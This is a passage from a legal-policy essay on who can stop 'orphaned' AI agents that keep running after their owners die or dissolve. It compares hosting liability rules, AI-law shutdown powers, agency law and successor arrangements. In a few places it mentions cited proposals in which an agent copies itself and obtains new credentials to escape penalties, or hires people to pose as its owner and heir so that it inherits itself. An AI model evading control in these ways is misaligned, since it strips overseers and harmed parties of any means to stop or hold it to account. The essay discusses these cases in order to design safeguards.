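The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on companies that carry or store other people's information online, covers cloud computing. *Hosting services*, guidance from the Finnish regulator Traficom, lists cloud computing alongside web hosting and file storage. A host is exempt from liability for what a customer stores if it doesn't know of illegal activity or content. Once it knows, it stays exempt only if it quickly removes the material or disables access to it. The EU's earlier E-Commerce Directive had the same two conditions. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the European Court of Justice, when applying that directive, also asked whether the host had played a neutral or an active role.

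The host's knowledge has to be specific. Under the adopted text, issued by the Council of the European Union, a host does not acquire it merely by being aware that some customers store illegal material. A notice gives the host this knowledge if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent business to identify and assess the problem. If a supplier wrote that the coffee-parts firm had dissolved and owed $2,000 for pump seals, the host would learn of a debt and a customer that no longer exists, but not of any illegal content. A notice that enclosed four fake invoices sent from the server would be much more likely to give the host specific knowledge.

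Legislators wrote these rules mainly for stored material, but an agent is only partly that, because the host stores the program and its notes while the harm comes from what the program does. The rule covers "illegal activity", so it can apply to a fraud in progress, and switching off the server is a plausible way to disable that activity. The rule does less for someone who has already paid a fake invoice. Under the regulation, requests should preferably go to the provider that can act against the specific item without disturbing lawful material. For fake invoices, that may be the mailbox company, which can block one account, whereas the host of a plain server can only turn everything off.

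Losing the exemption doesn't make a host liable either. The victim still needs a claim against it under national law, such as negligence.

In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof argues that hosts' role in society has changed greatly since the earlier directive, while their exemption seems to be widening. He is mainly concerned with companies that moderate public debate, but a firm renting out a $100 server is much closer to the passive storage business that the exemption suits.

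Courts and agencies can order a host to end an infringement even when the exemption protects it from damages. The legal basis for the order is national law or other EU law. The regulation adds conditions, such as that an order's territorial reach should not exceed what is strictly necessary. Authorities can also order a host to provide information that identifies a particular customer. If the coffee-parts agent broke consumer law, an authority could use such an order to learn the partners' names.

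Article 8, which Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reprints, bars governments from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor stored information or actively seek signs of illegal activity. A law requiring hosts to search every agent's files for fraud would probably violate it. A law requiring customers to confirm once a year that somebody is in charge of their agents is easier to defend, because the host would not be examining what customers store or looking for illegality.

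### Section 230 and the copyright notice rules

American law has no single equivalent. Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service generally keeps this protection even if it knows about the material. In *Ricci v. Teamsters Union Local 456* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the web host GoDaddy was immune from a defamation claim after it refused to remove newsletters from a website it hosted. The main exceptions cover federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

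If the coffee-parts agent emailed customers a false story about a competitor, Section 230 would probably protect the host. Its protection is less certain if the host is sued for keeping a machine running while the program on it broke into a hospital's network, because that claim concerns what the program did rather than what anyone published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a feature that allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast, because the claim concerned the design of the company's own product. A company selling a complete agent service designs much of what the agent can do, so it is more exposed to such claims than the host of a plain server.

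Copyright has its own rules, which are closer to the European ones. Under Section 512 of the Copyright Act, a host can avoid damages for infringing files its customers store if it doesn't know about the infringement, removes the files promptly once it learns of it or receives a proper notice, and meets some other conditions. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It doesn't have to monitor its service. The customer can object by sending a signed counter-notice, after which the host normally restores the files within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

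A copyright notice could get an orphaned agent's files removed if the agent had copied a manufacturer's product photographs, but the notice rules would not help a supplier whose only complaint was that the agent had no owner. A similar procedure might let the supplier send the host a certificate of dissolution for the firm that ran the agent, let the host suspend the server without fear of a lawsuit, and let anyone entitled to speak for the firm object. A person would have to sign the objection, since an agent with access to the firm's mailbox could easily send one. Neither Section 512 nor the Digital Services Act provides for such a notice.

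### When failing to stop somebody else is negligent

Under ordinary negligence law, a person usually has no duty to stop someone else from causing harm, even when doing so would be easy. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, such as a hospital's with a dangerous patient in its custody, and for people who give a dangerous thing to someone they know is unfit to use it. The general rule protects most hosts. In *Doe v. GTE Corp.* (2003), athletes secretly filmed in locker rooms sued the companies that hosted websites selling the videos. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the hosts and noted that the plaintiffs had cited no case requiring a service provider to take reasonable care to prevent injuries to third parties.

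Landlord liability for a tenant's dangerous dog is a less comfortable comparison for hosts. In *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975), a California appeals court held that a landlord who actually knew a tenant's dog was dangerous, and could make the tenant remove it, owed a duty of care to a child it attacked. The landlord had that power because he could end the tenancy at short notice. A cloud company that can close any account on 30 days' notice, and suspend some immediately, has at least as much power over a server.

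The landlord's duty depended on knowledge, which a host could gain from a warning. Suppose a supplier tells the coffee-parts host that the firm has dissolved. The host now knows that the agent has no owner, but has no reason to think it dangerous. Later, a hospital sends the host logs showing that the server is attacking the hospital's systems. If the host does nothing for two weeks and a patient is harmed, a court could more easily find that the host should have acted.

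The supplier's earlier message would matter too. A host that receives a complaint about an ordinary customer might reasonably forward it and give the customer a day to respond. Once the host knows that the agent no longer has a customer, forwarding the complaint achieves nothing. Knowing that an agent is orphaned may not create a duty to act, but it could shorten the time the host can reasonably wait after learning of a danger.

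Most losses caused by a trading agent would not lead to a successful negligence claim. Courts rarely award negligence damages to a stranger for a purely financial loss, so a supplier with $2,000 of unpaid invoices is in a much weaker position than an injured patient. The supplier may have a claim against the former partners, but the host made no promise to the supplier.

A duty that depends on knowledge also gives a cautious host a reason not to read its complaints. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by providing that a host does not lose its liability exemption merely because it searches for illegal content diligently and in good faith. The Act does not give the same assurance to a host that investigates whether its customers are alive.

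### AI laws that depend on a customer

The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI systems, places its duty to suspend on the deployer, the person or organisation using the system. Under Article 26(5), deployers of a high-risk system must suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed. The coffee-parts agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants for a recruitment agency could be.

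If the recruitment agency dissolved and the agent kept rejecting applicants, nobody would be left to suspend it. The Act requires the system's provider to build in a "stop" button, but that wouldn't help, because the button is for overseers whom the deployer appoints. Perez points out that no public authority can press it. Authorities can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, and a recall can include disabling the system. But they direct these orders to operators such as the provider and deployer, not to the firm renting out the server.

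The provider might be gone as well. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties for that system. If the recruitment agency had done this, its dissolution would have removed both the provider and the deployer. The original maker would owe the agency information and technical access, but the agency would no longer exist to request them.

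Korea and Vietnam give officials powers that depend less on the customer.

| Provision | What triggers it | Who can act | If the customer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer has reason to suspect a risk from a high-risk system | The deployer | Nobody is left to carry out the duty |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown from developers, providers or users | The agency can ask the developer or provider |
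| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | A serious incident | Developers and providers must respond, and the state can require suspension | The developer, provider and state can still act |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | Officials determine that a system already running when the law took effect risks serious harm | The state can request suspension or termination | The power does not depend on the customer noticing |

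In Korea, anyone who receives a request from a central agency must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated body supports it. Vietnam's Article 12 lets officials step in without waiting for the company to fail. Article 35 applies to older systems during a transition that lasts 12 months from March 2026, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance.

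These powers would be useful against an orphaned agent that endangered people, but none would apply to the coffee-parts agent as long as the worst it did was order too many pump seals.

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez compared forty national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and the Vietnamese law. He counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a system to have the capacity to stop. Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply, for example, to a service or a licence to use the system.

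None of the forty instruments covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors or the power supply. They also lack practical arrangements that an orphaned agent would need. None requires the firms behind one agent to cooperate in stopping it, or settles who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

Perez also found that most instruments depend on the regulated company recognising the danger, or on officials having already discovered a breach. Only Korea's emergency power and Vietnam's transitional power have risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company. A company may misjudge its own system, and once dissolved it cannot assess the system at all.

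The survey is good evidence that AI law has neglected hosts, but weaker evidence that no law applies to them, because Perez left out general laws that happen to apply to AI and does not claim to have covered every jurisdiction. Courts can issue orders even when nobody knows who is responsible. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), the English High Court granted an injunction against unidentified people to stop them spreading a woman's intimate photographs. American courts have handled cases against the unnamed operators of the Waledac and Coreflood botnets, which were networks of hijacked computers. If an orphaned agent broke the law, a victim could ask a court for help without finding its former owner, though few suppliers would pay a lawyer to do so over an order as small as a box of seals.

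### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database also measured how often anybody halts a harmful system. He used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards, and set aside 80 to develop his classification method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the rest by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

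In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system during the harm. Perez did not count a later withdrawal as a stop. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one knocked into a small child, but that robot had already resumed its patrol.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 resulted from government orders and 41 from court orders. Platforms or cloud providers made another 34, and an automatic mechanism inside the system triggered the other 32. Infrastructure firms therefore made about 14% of the stops and acted in fewer than 3% of all the incidents. Still, these cases show that they sometimes intervene without any of the AI laws requiring them to.

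Among cases where nobody stopped the system, Perez distinguished 340 in which a stop was available but unused from 632 in which one was possible but absent. In 506 of the 632, there was no legal or institutional means of requiring the stop, and in the other 126 the technology was missing. Missing technology was the more common problem for the highly autonomous, or agentic, systems in this group, which were mostly vehicles and robots.

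These classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60% of the time on feasibility. Perez resolved disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the agentic and physical-harm cases himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The number of legal gaps is large partly because he treated harms from deepfakes spread through platforms as legal problems, even though no reliable technology can screen out such material beforehand. The database also favours visible harm, so an orphaned agent that answered emails for ten months without visible harm would not appear in it.

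Under Perez's definitions, the coffee-parts agent is probably a case where a stop was available but unused, since its host can already switch it off but the supplier can't make the host do so. A narrow duty to respond to good evidence might solve this, but giving hosts more authority would not.

### Limits on searching customers' data

A law that made hosts search for orphaned agents would conflict with promises they have made to customers. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys, and that they also sell confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware so that the host can't read it. If the coffee-parts partners had used these services, the host could not have inspected the agent's notes without new tools.

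In the United States, compulsory searches also raise a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches by the government and by private companies acting as its agents. Lu compares this to the law on child sexual abuse images, which requires online services to report images they find. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not become a government agent, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. A rule requiring a host to report a dissolution it already knows about would resemble that law, but one requiring it to read agents' notes for signs that an owner had died would be much riskier.

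Legal protection also depends on the type of data. Courts have generally given little protection to business records such as the phone numbers a person dials, and Lu expects them to treat computing usage and payment data similarly. She argues that encrypted content deserves protection, though courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud. Courts also disagree about how much accepting a company's terms of service reduces a customer's privacy. A check that relied on payments and sign-in dates would therefore be easier to defend legally than one that opened the agent's files, even if the files were more informative.

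Even if a dead customer has no privacy left to protect, the host doesn't know in advance which customers have died, so it would have to search living people's files to find them. The agent's mailbox also contains messages from living people, including the customers and suppliers the agent deals with.

Lu also argues that the government would be compelling speech, which the First Amendment restricts, if it made a host write software to break its own encryption, because the code would contradict the company's public commitment to privacy. Courts have not settled the argument. In 2016, Apple resisted an order to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts resolved the case. Some scholars reply that code that only performs a function isn't speech. Requiring hosts to report plain facts, such as a missed payment, is much less likely to violate the First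 Amendment than requiring them to judge whether an agent is unsupervised.

These limits mostly affect how a host finds an orphan, because it can suspend a server without reading any files. A lawful suspension doesn't let the host share what it has stored, however. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer storage or messaging to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies threatening death or serious injury. A host that came across the coffee-parts agent's order book couldn't simply email it to the suppliers.

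### The bankruptcy stay

When a person or company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay bars creditors from collecting earlier debts or taking control of the bankrupt's property without the court's permission. A host that switched off a server the day after the filing because of an older unpaid bill could violate the stay. The Bankruptcy Code also generally prevents a supplier from ending a continuing contract merely because its customer has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. This could prevent AWS from using part of its ceased-to-operate clause in the cases that the wording seems to fit best.

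In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the city had not broken the automatic stay's rule against taking control of a bankrupt's property merely by keeping cars it had impounded before their owners filed for bankruptcy. A host that suspended a customer's server before the customer filed, and left it off afterwards, could point to that decision, but a host that suspended the server after the filing could not. Other parts of the stay could still apply in either case.

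British law also restricts hosts. If an insolvency practitioner asks for service to continue, a supplier of essential services, which include data storage and website hosting, generally can't demand payment of the insolvent company's old bills first.

The stay is less of an obstacle to stopping orphans than it first appears. The coffee-parts host would face no stay if the partners had closed the business without filing for bankruptcy. In a bankruptcy liquidation, a trustee answers for the agent, though a host that knows of the filing may hesitate to turn the agent off before the trustee learns that the agent exists. The host can ask the court to lift the stay, but telephoning the trustee will usually be quicker.

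## Suspending an agent versus directing it

Many orphaned agents have no trustee the host can contact. The coffee-parts partners closed their firm without filing for bankruptcy, and a dead hobbyist's family may never have heard of the photo sorter. A host that learns its customer is gone must then decide what to do with the agent. Its options range from slowing the program down to giving the whole business to someone else.

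### Seven interventions, from slight to deep

The table orders the options by how far the host would enter the customer's affairs.

| Intervention | Access the host needs | Authority the host needs | Harm if the customer is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | Control of the server's speed or of the rate of model calls | A right to reduce its own service | Late replies and missed deadlines |
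| Block its outgoing actions | Control of the network connection or of the agent's tools | A right to restrict its own service | Orders, payments and messages fail |
| Pause it and take a snapshot | Control of the virtual machine and its disk | A right to suspend service and keep a copy of the data | The business stops until the host restarts the server |
| Search its records for a contact | A disk the host can read | Permission to open the customer's files | Strangers read private messages, and nobody can undo that |
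| Let pending work finish | A list of open tasks and a way to refuse new ones | A right to keep acting for the customer | New customers get no answer, and old tasks go ahead unchecked |
| Instruct the agent | Write access to its instructions | Authority to speak for the customer | The agent makes false statements in the customer's name |
| Hand it to a successor | Control of the account and every credential | Proof that the successor has a right to it | A stranger gets the business, perhaps for good |

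When a host slows, blocks or pauses an agent, it only withholds its own service. When it lets the agent finish its work, instructs it or hands it over, it acts in the customer's place. Searching the records lies between the two, because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour but lets the host read what the customer meant to keep private.

Slowing the coffee-parts server would have almost no effect because its processor is nearly idle. The model provider could do more by limiting the agent to ten calls a day. The agent would then place fewer orders, and a partner who was still around might hear complaints about late replies.

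The host of a plain server can block the agent's actions only by cutting its network connection. The agent reaches its model and mailbox through that connection, so cutting it stops the agent in practice, although the program keeps running and retries every thirty minutes. A managed service could remove only the ordering tool, but some of the agent's emails would then promise parts that nobody was going to buy.

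Pausing an agent keeps its data, but the agent may not resume exactly where it left off. A snapshot of only the disk preserves the agent's notes but loses whatever the program was doing. If the agent had sent a payment but not yet recorded it, it might send the payment again after a restart. A snapshot that includes memory reduces this risk.

Once the server is off, the host can take its time looking for a contact. It can start with its own billing records, which may include a partner's phone number, and leave the agent's files unopened until an heir or a court gives permission.

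Letting an agent finish pending work requires the host to know more than pausing it does. If the coffee-parts agent has taken money for twelve parts and bought nine, the host must know which orders are open to let it buy the other three and nothing else. On a plain server, the host would have to get that information by reading the agent's notes or asking the agent.

Instructing the agent is technically easy. The host adds a line to the instruction files, and the coffee-parts agent might well act on it within half an hour, though not necessarily as the host intended. A handover takes the most work because the successor needs the server, the mailbox, the supplier accounts and the card, and a different company controls each.

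### When a halt does damage

The case for directing an agent is strongest when suspending it would harm people who rely on it. For example, a start-up's only founder might die while its agent is still texting medication reminders to 300 patients of a clinic at eight each morning. If the host learned of the death late one evening and suspended the agent at midnight, the patients would get no reminder the next morning, and some would assume that no dose was due. With one instruction, the host could instead have the agent tell every patient that the reminders will end on Friday and that they should call the clinic.

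A halt can also interrupt a batch of payments. If the host pauses an agent after it has refunded 25 of 40 customers, the other 15 may wait months for their money, even though the agent would have finished in ten more minutes.

In cases like these, the host may be the only party that can act in time. The clinic dealt with the start-up and doesn't know where its server is, and the founder's family doesn't know that the agent exists. A court could appoint someone to take charge, but not before eight o'clock.

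English law gives some support to people who look after another person's property without an agreement. In *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*, salvors had kept a ship's cargo from deteriorating after their salvage agreement ended. The House of Lords held in 1982 that they owed the cargo's owner a duty of care and could charge the owner for reasonable expenses (Lee and See, *Rethinking Unjust Enrichment, Bailment and Necessity*). The judges relied on bailment, the law on holding someone else's goods. Lord Simon saw good reason to confine a separate doctrine, "agency of necessity", to cases about whether the holder can bind the owner to contracts with other people.

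By analogy, a host could rely on bailment to keep a customer's disk safe and charge for the storage. It would need a justification closer to necessity to make an agent buy stock or issue refunds, because those acts bind the customer to other people. The message to the patients is easier to defend because it doesn't commit the customer to anything and the danger is immediate.

A holder who only keeps property safe can still leave much of the work undone. Mondaq's *Sinokor Merchant Marine Co Ltd v. The Owners and/or Demise Charterers* describes a company that had chartered a ship, became insolvent in the shipping slump of late 2008 and stopped paying. The shipowners ended the charter while the ship was in Hong Kong and refused to carry the containers on board to mainland China and South Korea. The cargo was undamaged, but the carrier that had promised to deliver it had to arrange other transport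 and sued the owners for the cost.

### Why the host is a poor choice to give the orders

Even in the reminder case, the host would be guessing. If the clinic had already moved half its patients to another service without the host knowing, the message would worry people whose reminders were going to continue. A notice that the coffee-parts firm had closed would be wrong if the partners had sold the business to a new company that kept the name. Pausing an agent can also be a mistake, but it doesn't tell anyone something false in the customer's name.

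The host also earns more the longer the agent runs. A firm that supplied both the server and the model would take $400 a month from the coffee-parts account. If it could wind the business down at its own pace, it would earn $4,000 over ten months but only about $130 over ten days. A firm that sells prepaid credit and keeps any unspent balance would instead be tempted to stop agents early.

Charging for storage creates a milder version of this problem. In *ENE Kos 1 Ltd v Petroleo Brasileiro SA (No 2)* (2012, summarised in WLR Daily), shipowners withdrew a ship because the charterer hadn't paid, while the charterer's cargo was still on board. The UK Supreme Court held that the owners could charge the market rate until the charterer removed the cargo. This is fair to a holder stuck with someone else's property, but a host that could charge this way would have less reason to look hard for an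 heir.

Some hosts compete with their customers. Amazon rents out servers and runs a large online shop, and it could learn the firm's suppliers, prices and regular buyers from the coffee-parts agent's notes. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and owes that principal loyalty. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, the agent must not compete with the principal, use the principal's confidential information for anyone else, or deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, and a host owed money by its customer is itself an opposing party.

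A principal can consent to such conflicts, but only for a specific act or a specified type of transaction, and only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the important facts. A customer who has gone can't consent, so any consent would have to come at sign-up, and a general clause in a click-through agreement would probably be too vague.

A host that gives orders also starts to look like the agent's operator. In the EU, it could lose its exemption from liability, because writing an agent's instructions is hardly a neutral role. It might also become the deployer under the EU AI Act. If the reminder agent sent a patient the wrong dose while following the host's instructions, the patient would have a much better claim against the host than if the host had only supplied the server.

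These objections are strong against giving hosts open-ended control but weaker against letting them send a single message. A rule could let a host send one factual notice when a halt would endanger someone, and forbid it to buy, sell, pay or promise anything. The host would still need to be sure enough that the notice was accurate.

### Authority after the customer's death

An AI program isn't an agent in the legal sense, because legal agency requires two parties who both agree to it. But agency law governs any person who steps in to run the program, and courts may borrow from it when suppliers dispute an order.

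Under the American Law Institute's rules, the death of an individual principal ends an agent's actual authority, the authority the principal really gave, only once the agent has notice of the death. An assistant who orders pump seals the next morning, before she has heard, still has authority to do so. If the principal is a firm, authority ends when the firm ceases to exist or begins the process of closing, unless the law provides otherwise, and the rule doesn't mention notice. The coffee-parts firm's human agents would therefore have lost their authority by 1 January, apart from any power the law left them to wind up its affairs.

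Courts and legislatures have disagreed about how to treat people who unknowingly deal with a dead person's agent. In the 1889 case *Weber v. Bridgman*, the court treated an act under a power of attorney as void because the principal had already died, even though the other party didn't know. Arizona has a more lenient rule for durable powers of attorney, which continue if the principal loses capacity. Under the state legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, an act done in good faith by someone who doesn't know of the death binds the principal's successors.

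Neither Arizona's rule nor the rule about notice would help a host that instructs an orphaned agent, because the host steps in only after it learns that the customer has gone, and a human assistant who knew that would be obliged to stop.

The meaning of notice is less clear for a program. If a supplier's email mentions that the firm has closed, a human assistant who reads it should stop ordering. The model may process the same sentence and keep ordering, without any person learning of the closure.

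Suppliers may also rely on an agent's apparent authority, which comes from what the principal led them to believe. It lasts until they can no longer reasonably believe that the agent acts for the principal. This is a reason to tell suppliers that the firm has closed, since they then can't reasonably ship more seals on its credit. But the host can notify them without speaking through the agent. The mailbox company could return each message with a note, in its own name, saying that it has suspended the account.

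Under the Michigan case *In Re Capuzzi Estate*, a principal's death does not revoke actions the agent had already completed. If an agent sends a refund on Monday and the cloud customer it works for dies on Tuesday, the refund stands, but a refund the agent had only drafted still needs someone to authorize it.

An individual's illness, unlike death, does not necessarily end an agent's authority. Loss of capacity ends it only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, and a written document can preserve the authority even then. A host that redirected the agent while a customer spent six weeks in hospital would be overriding instructions that were still in force.

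A power given as security for a duty, such as a debt, can outlast its creator's death if the duty does too. A host could ask for such a power at sign-up to secure payment of its bill, but that would not make the host suitable to look after the customer's business.

### Warehouses, domain names and outsourcing contracts

Other businesses already deal with customers who vanish or stop performing. Their rules suit different stages of an orphaned agent's life.

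#### A warehouse keeper's duties

*Termination of Storage at Warehouse's Option* (New York State Senate, 2014), part of the state's commercial code, lets a warehouse keeper sell goods that nobody collects. The keeper must first notify the customer, and anyone else known to claim an interest in the goods, to pay the charges and remove the goods. If the contract sets no end date, they get at least 30 days. After that, the keeper may sell the goods, keep what it is owed from the proceeds and hold the rest for the owner. Until the sale, anyone with a right to the goods can demand them.

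If the goods are about to spoil, or to lose so much value that they won't cover the bill, the keeper can set a shorter deadline and hold a public sale a week after a single advertisement. If they turn out to be a hazard that it didn't know about when it accepted them, it can sell them without advertising, or dispose of them if a reasonable effort to sell them fails. Meanwhile, the New York State Senate's *Duty of Care; Contractual Limitation of Warehouse's Liability* (2014) makes the keeper liable for damage that a reasonably careful person would have prevented.

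These rules fit an agent that the host has already paused. The host would notify everyone with a known claim, take care of the disk, and hold any unspent money for whoever is entitled to it. It could act faster if an intruder had taken over the server, just as someone storing goods can when the goods are hazardous.

The warehouse rules on sale are a poor fit here, because the coffee-parts disk contains other people's letters and working passwords, and a buyer would get both. The rules also give no guidance on running an agent, because they cover stored goods, which take no actions.

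#### Grace periods for internet domains

The rules for expired domains are more useful before a halt, when the host isn't sure whether anyone is still there. ICANN, the domain name body, requires the companies that register names to warn the holder about a month before expiry, about a week before, and within five days afterwards if the holder hasn't renewed. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* also requires them to interrupt the domain for up to eight days while the holder can still renew it, so that its website and email stop working. For most types of domain, the old holder then has 30 days after deletion to recover the name, and nobody else can take it during that time.

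ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* describes the deliberate interruption of an expired domain as a last way of telling its holder that it has expired. A host could similarly pause a server for a day and watch for a reaction, which the agent couldn't fake from a server that was off. A nightly backup might not run on the chosen night, though, so the host would have to wait longer before a lack of reaction meant anything.

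ICANN also recommends that domain holders give a second email address that doesn't depend on the domain. For an agent, this should be an address whose mail the agent can't read.

The scheme starts from the domain's expiry date, so nobody has to judge whether the holder has died. But a domain that renews automatically doesn't expire while the card on file can be charged, so a host that adopted the scheme would have to start it from something else, such as a missed 90-day confirmation by a person.

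#### Step-in rights in outsourcing

Outsourcing contracts come closest to allowing direction. The Australian Department of Finance's *Step-in Rights* contains a model clause for government contracts under which the buyer may, but need not, take over a service when the supplier defaults. The buyer sends a written notice, then does the work itself or brings in a third party. The supplier must help and follow the buyer's directions. The buyer stops paying for the part it has taken over and can recover reasonable extra costs. It returns the work by a second notice once the supplier can resume it. Insolvency law may restrict the right, and the department advises buyers to get legal advice before using it against an insolvent supplier.

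This right belongs to the buyer, not to the firm that supplies the computers. That suits the medication reminders, because the clinic knows its patients and what the messages are for. Its contract with the start-up could let it take over the agent if the founder disappeared. The host and the model provider would have to agree beforehand to act on the clinic's notice, since the start-up would no longer be there to help. There would also be no one to hand the service back to, so the clinic would have to adopt the agent or move its patients elsewhere.

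A step-in right would do little in the case of the coffee-parts agent. A café that buys four gaskets a year won't negotiate such a right, and no single buyer has a reason to run the shop.

### Personhood for an agent with no owner

Some researchers doubt that the law can always find a person to take over. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner's death. When it harms someone, the victim finds nobody to hold responsible.

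Ownership and guardianship are two ways of attaching a responsible person to an AI system. An owner has rights over the system as property and answers for it. A guardian manages the system's affairs for its benefit, as people do for a child or for New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. Both arrangements are weak even when the person is present, because an owner or guardian can argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw a particular decision. Both fail completely when the person has died or is hiding behind anonymous companies. A law requiring every AI system to have a human sponsor would fail in the same way once the sponsor died or disappeared.

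Leibo and colleagues propose a default legal status for the AI system itself, without claiming that it is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a system could be sued and penalized without having a vote. They model this on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owners don't appear. Similarly, a court could seize an AI system's operating money, "arrest" its software or revoke a registration it needed to do business.

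The money could come from a fund set aside in advance. Roman slave owners sometimes gave a slave a separate fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and were liable only up to its value. An AI system could likewise need registered capital or insurance before it started work. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They suggest using lasting identities and money at stake to discourage this.

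For the coffee-parts agent, the status would mostly help people get paid. If a supplier owed $2,000 could sue the agent itself, the card would hold about $3,200 on 1 March but only $400 by 1 October, which is why a separate fund would matter. The status would not settle who decides what the agent does next, and the host or model provider would still have to carry out a court's order to stop it. Arresting a ship also puts pressure on an owner who wants the ship back. An orphaned agent has no owner to pressure, so a penalty could stop it or compensate a victim but would probably not deter it.

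Leibo and colleagues describe a "relational" system in which an agent can't legally operate unless it belongs to a network of supervisors and peers who accept duties to monitor it. If such a network checked its members regularly, an agent that lost its supervisor could lose its permission to operate before it harmed anyone.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* instead proposes that an AI system nobody can trace to an owner should belong to the first person who gains decrypted access to it, much as a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. Amazon would not own a system just because it ran on Amazon's servers, since the company did nothing to attract the system and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

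That is a sensible reason not to give orphaned agents to their hosts, but capture would be a bad rule for the coffee-parts agent because it would reward the first stranger to break into a disk full of customers' letters. The rule wouldn't apply anyway, since the account records lead back to the partners. The agent is more like a wallet left in a restaurant, which the restaurant's owner typically keeps safe for a time in case someone returns for it.

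### A successor named at sign-up

Customers could settle most of these questions in advance. When the coffee-parts partners opened their account, the host could have asked them whom to contact if they couldn't be reached, who could report that the firm had closed, and what should happen to the agent then. Their answers would have given the host the specific consent that it can't get later.

The accountant suits this role, as she would in the advance agreements that Perez proposes, because she prepares the final accounts and will almost certainly hear of the closure. But if she acted as the firm's agent, her authority under agency law could end when the firm closed, just when the host needed to hear from her. It is safer for her only to report the closure, and for the host to act under its own agreement with the partners.

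The customers could also write the closing steps in advance. An ordinary script is better for this than an AI model because it sends the same message every time. The script could cancel the monthly standing orders and tell everyone with an open order that the firm had closed and whom to contact. The host would run it without reading the order book or writing any of the messages, so the instruction would still come from the customers.

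Suppose the firm dissolves on 1 January and the accountant reports it on 20 January. The host phones both partners at the numbers they gave and gives them seven days to object. Meanwhile, the model provider refuses the agent's calls, so the agent can't place new orders. On 27 January the host runs the script, pauses the server and keeps a copy of the disk until 27 April in case someone has a claim to it. The agent stops trading on 20 January instead of 1 November, and about $3,600 of the original $4,000 is left for creditors or the partners.

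Hu and Fangting explore a more ambitious version in their fictional standard for agents on a blockchain. After proof of the owner's death, a named heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, a vote chooses a steward, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a common pool. Hu and Fangting also describe how this design could be abused. Someone could bribe the people who certify deaths, or hide a real death so that whoever held the keys kept receiving the agent's earnings. A contract that pays out on a particular person's death could even give someone a reason to kill that person. The remedies include several independent certifiers, a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and a delay before any transfer.

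These dangers are much smaller if the contact can only stop the agent. A competitor who impersonated the accountant could make the coffee-parts firm lose up to a week of orders, but would never get the mailbox or the supplier accounts. An heir who wanted to take over the agent would still have to prove a right to it, for example by showing the host a court document.

In the last attack Hu and Fangting imagine, an agent hires people to pose as its human owner and heir, so that it inherits itself. On a rented server, the coffee-parts agent could become its own successor contact by accident, if a partner gave the firm's general email address as the contact. The host should therefore insist on a telephone number and call it once at the start.

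Contacts also go out of date as accountants retire and businesses change firms, so the host would have to ask about them every year or so. Some hobbyists will have nobody to name, and many customers will leave the form blank if the host lets them. For those accounts, the host would have to rely on a narrow right to pause the agent when there is good evidence that the customer has died or the business has dissolved.

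The partners would also have to agree on what happens if they fall out. One of them might object on 22 January because he wants to keep selling gaskets alone. They could have agreed at sign-up that either partner can stop the agent but both must consent to restart it, so the host would not have to judge whose firm it was.

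## Mistaken suspensions, notice, appeal and restoration

A host with the right to pause agents whose customers are gone will sometimes pause one whose customer is still there. Two suspensions in the spring of 2026 illustrate the effects of such a mistake, although neither concerned an orphaned agent. In both cases, the supplier restored access within a day.

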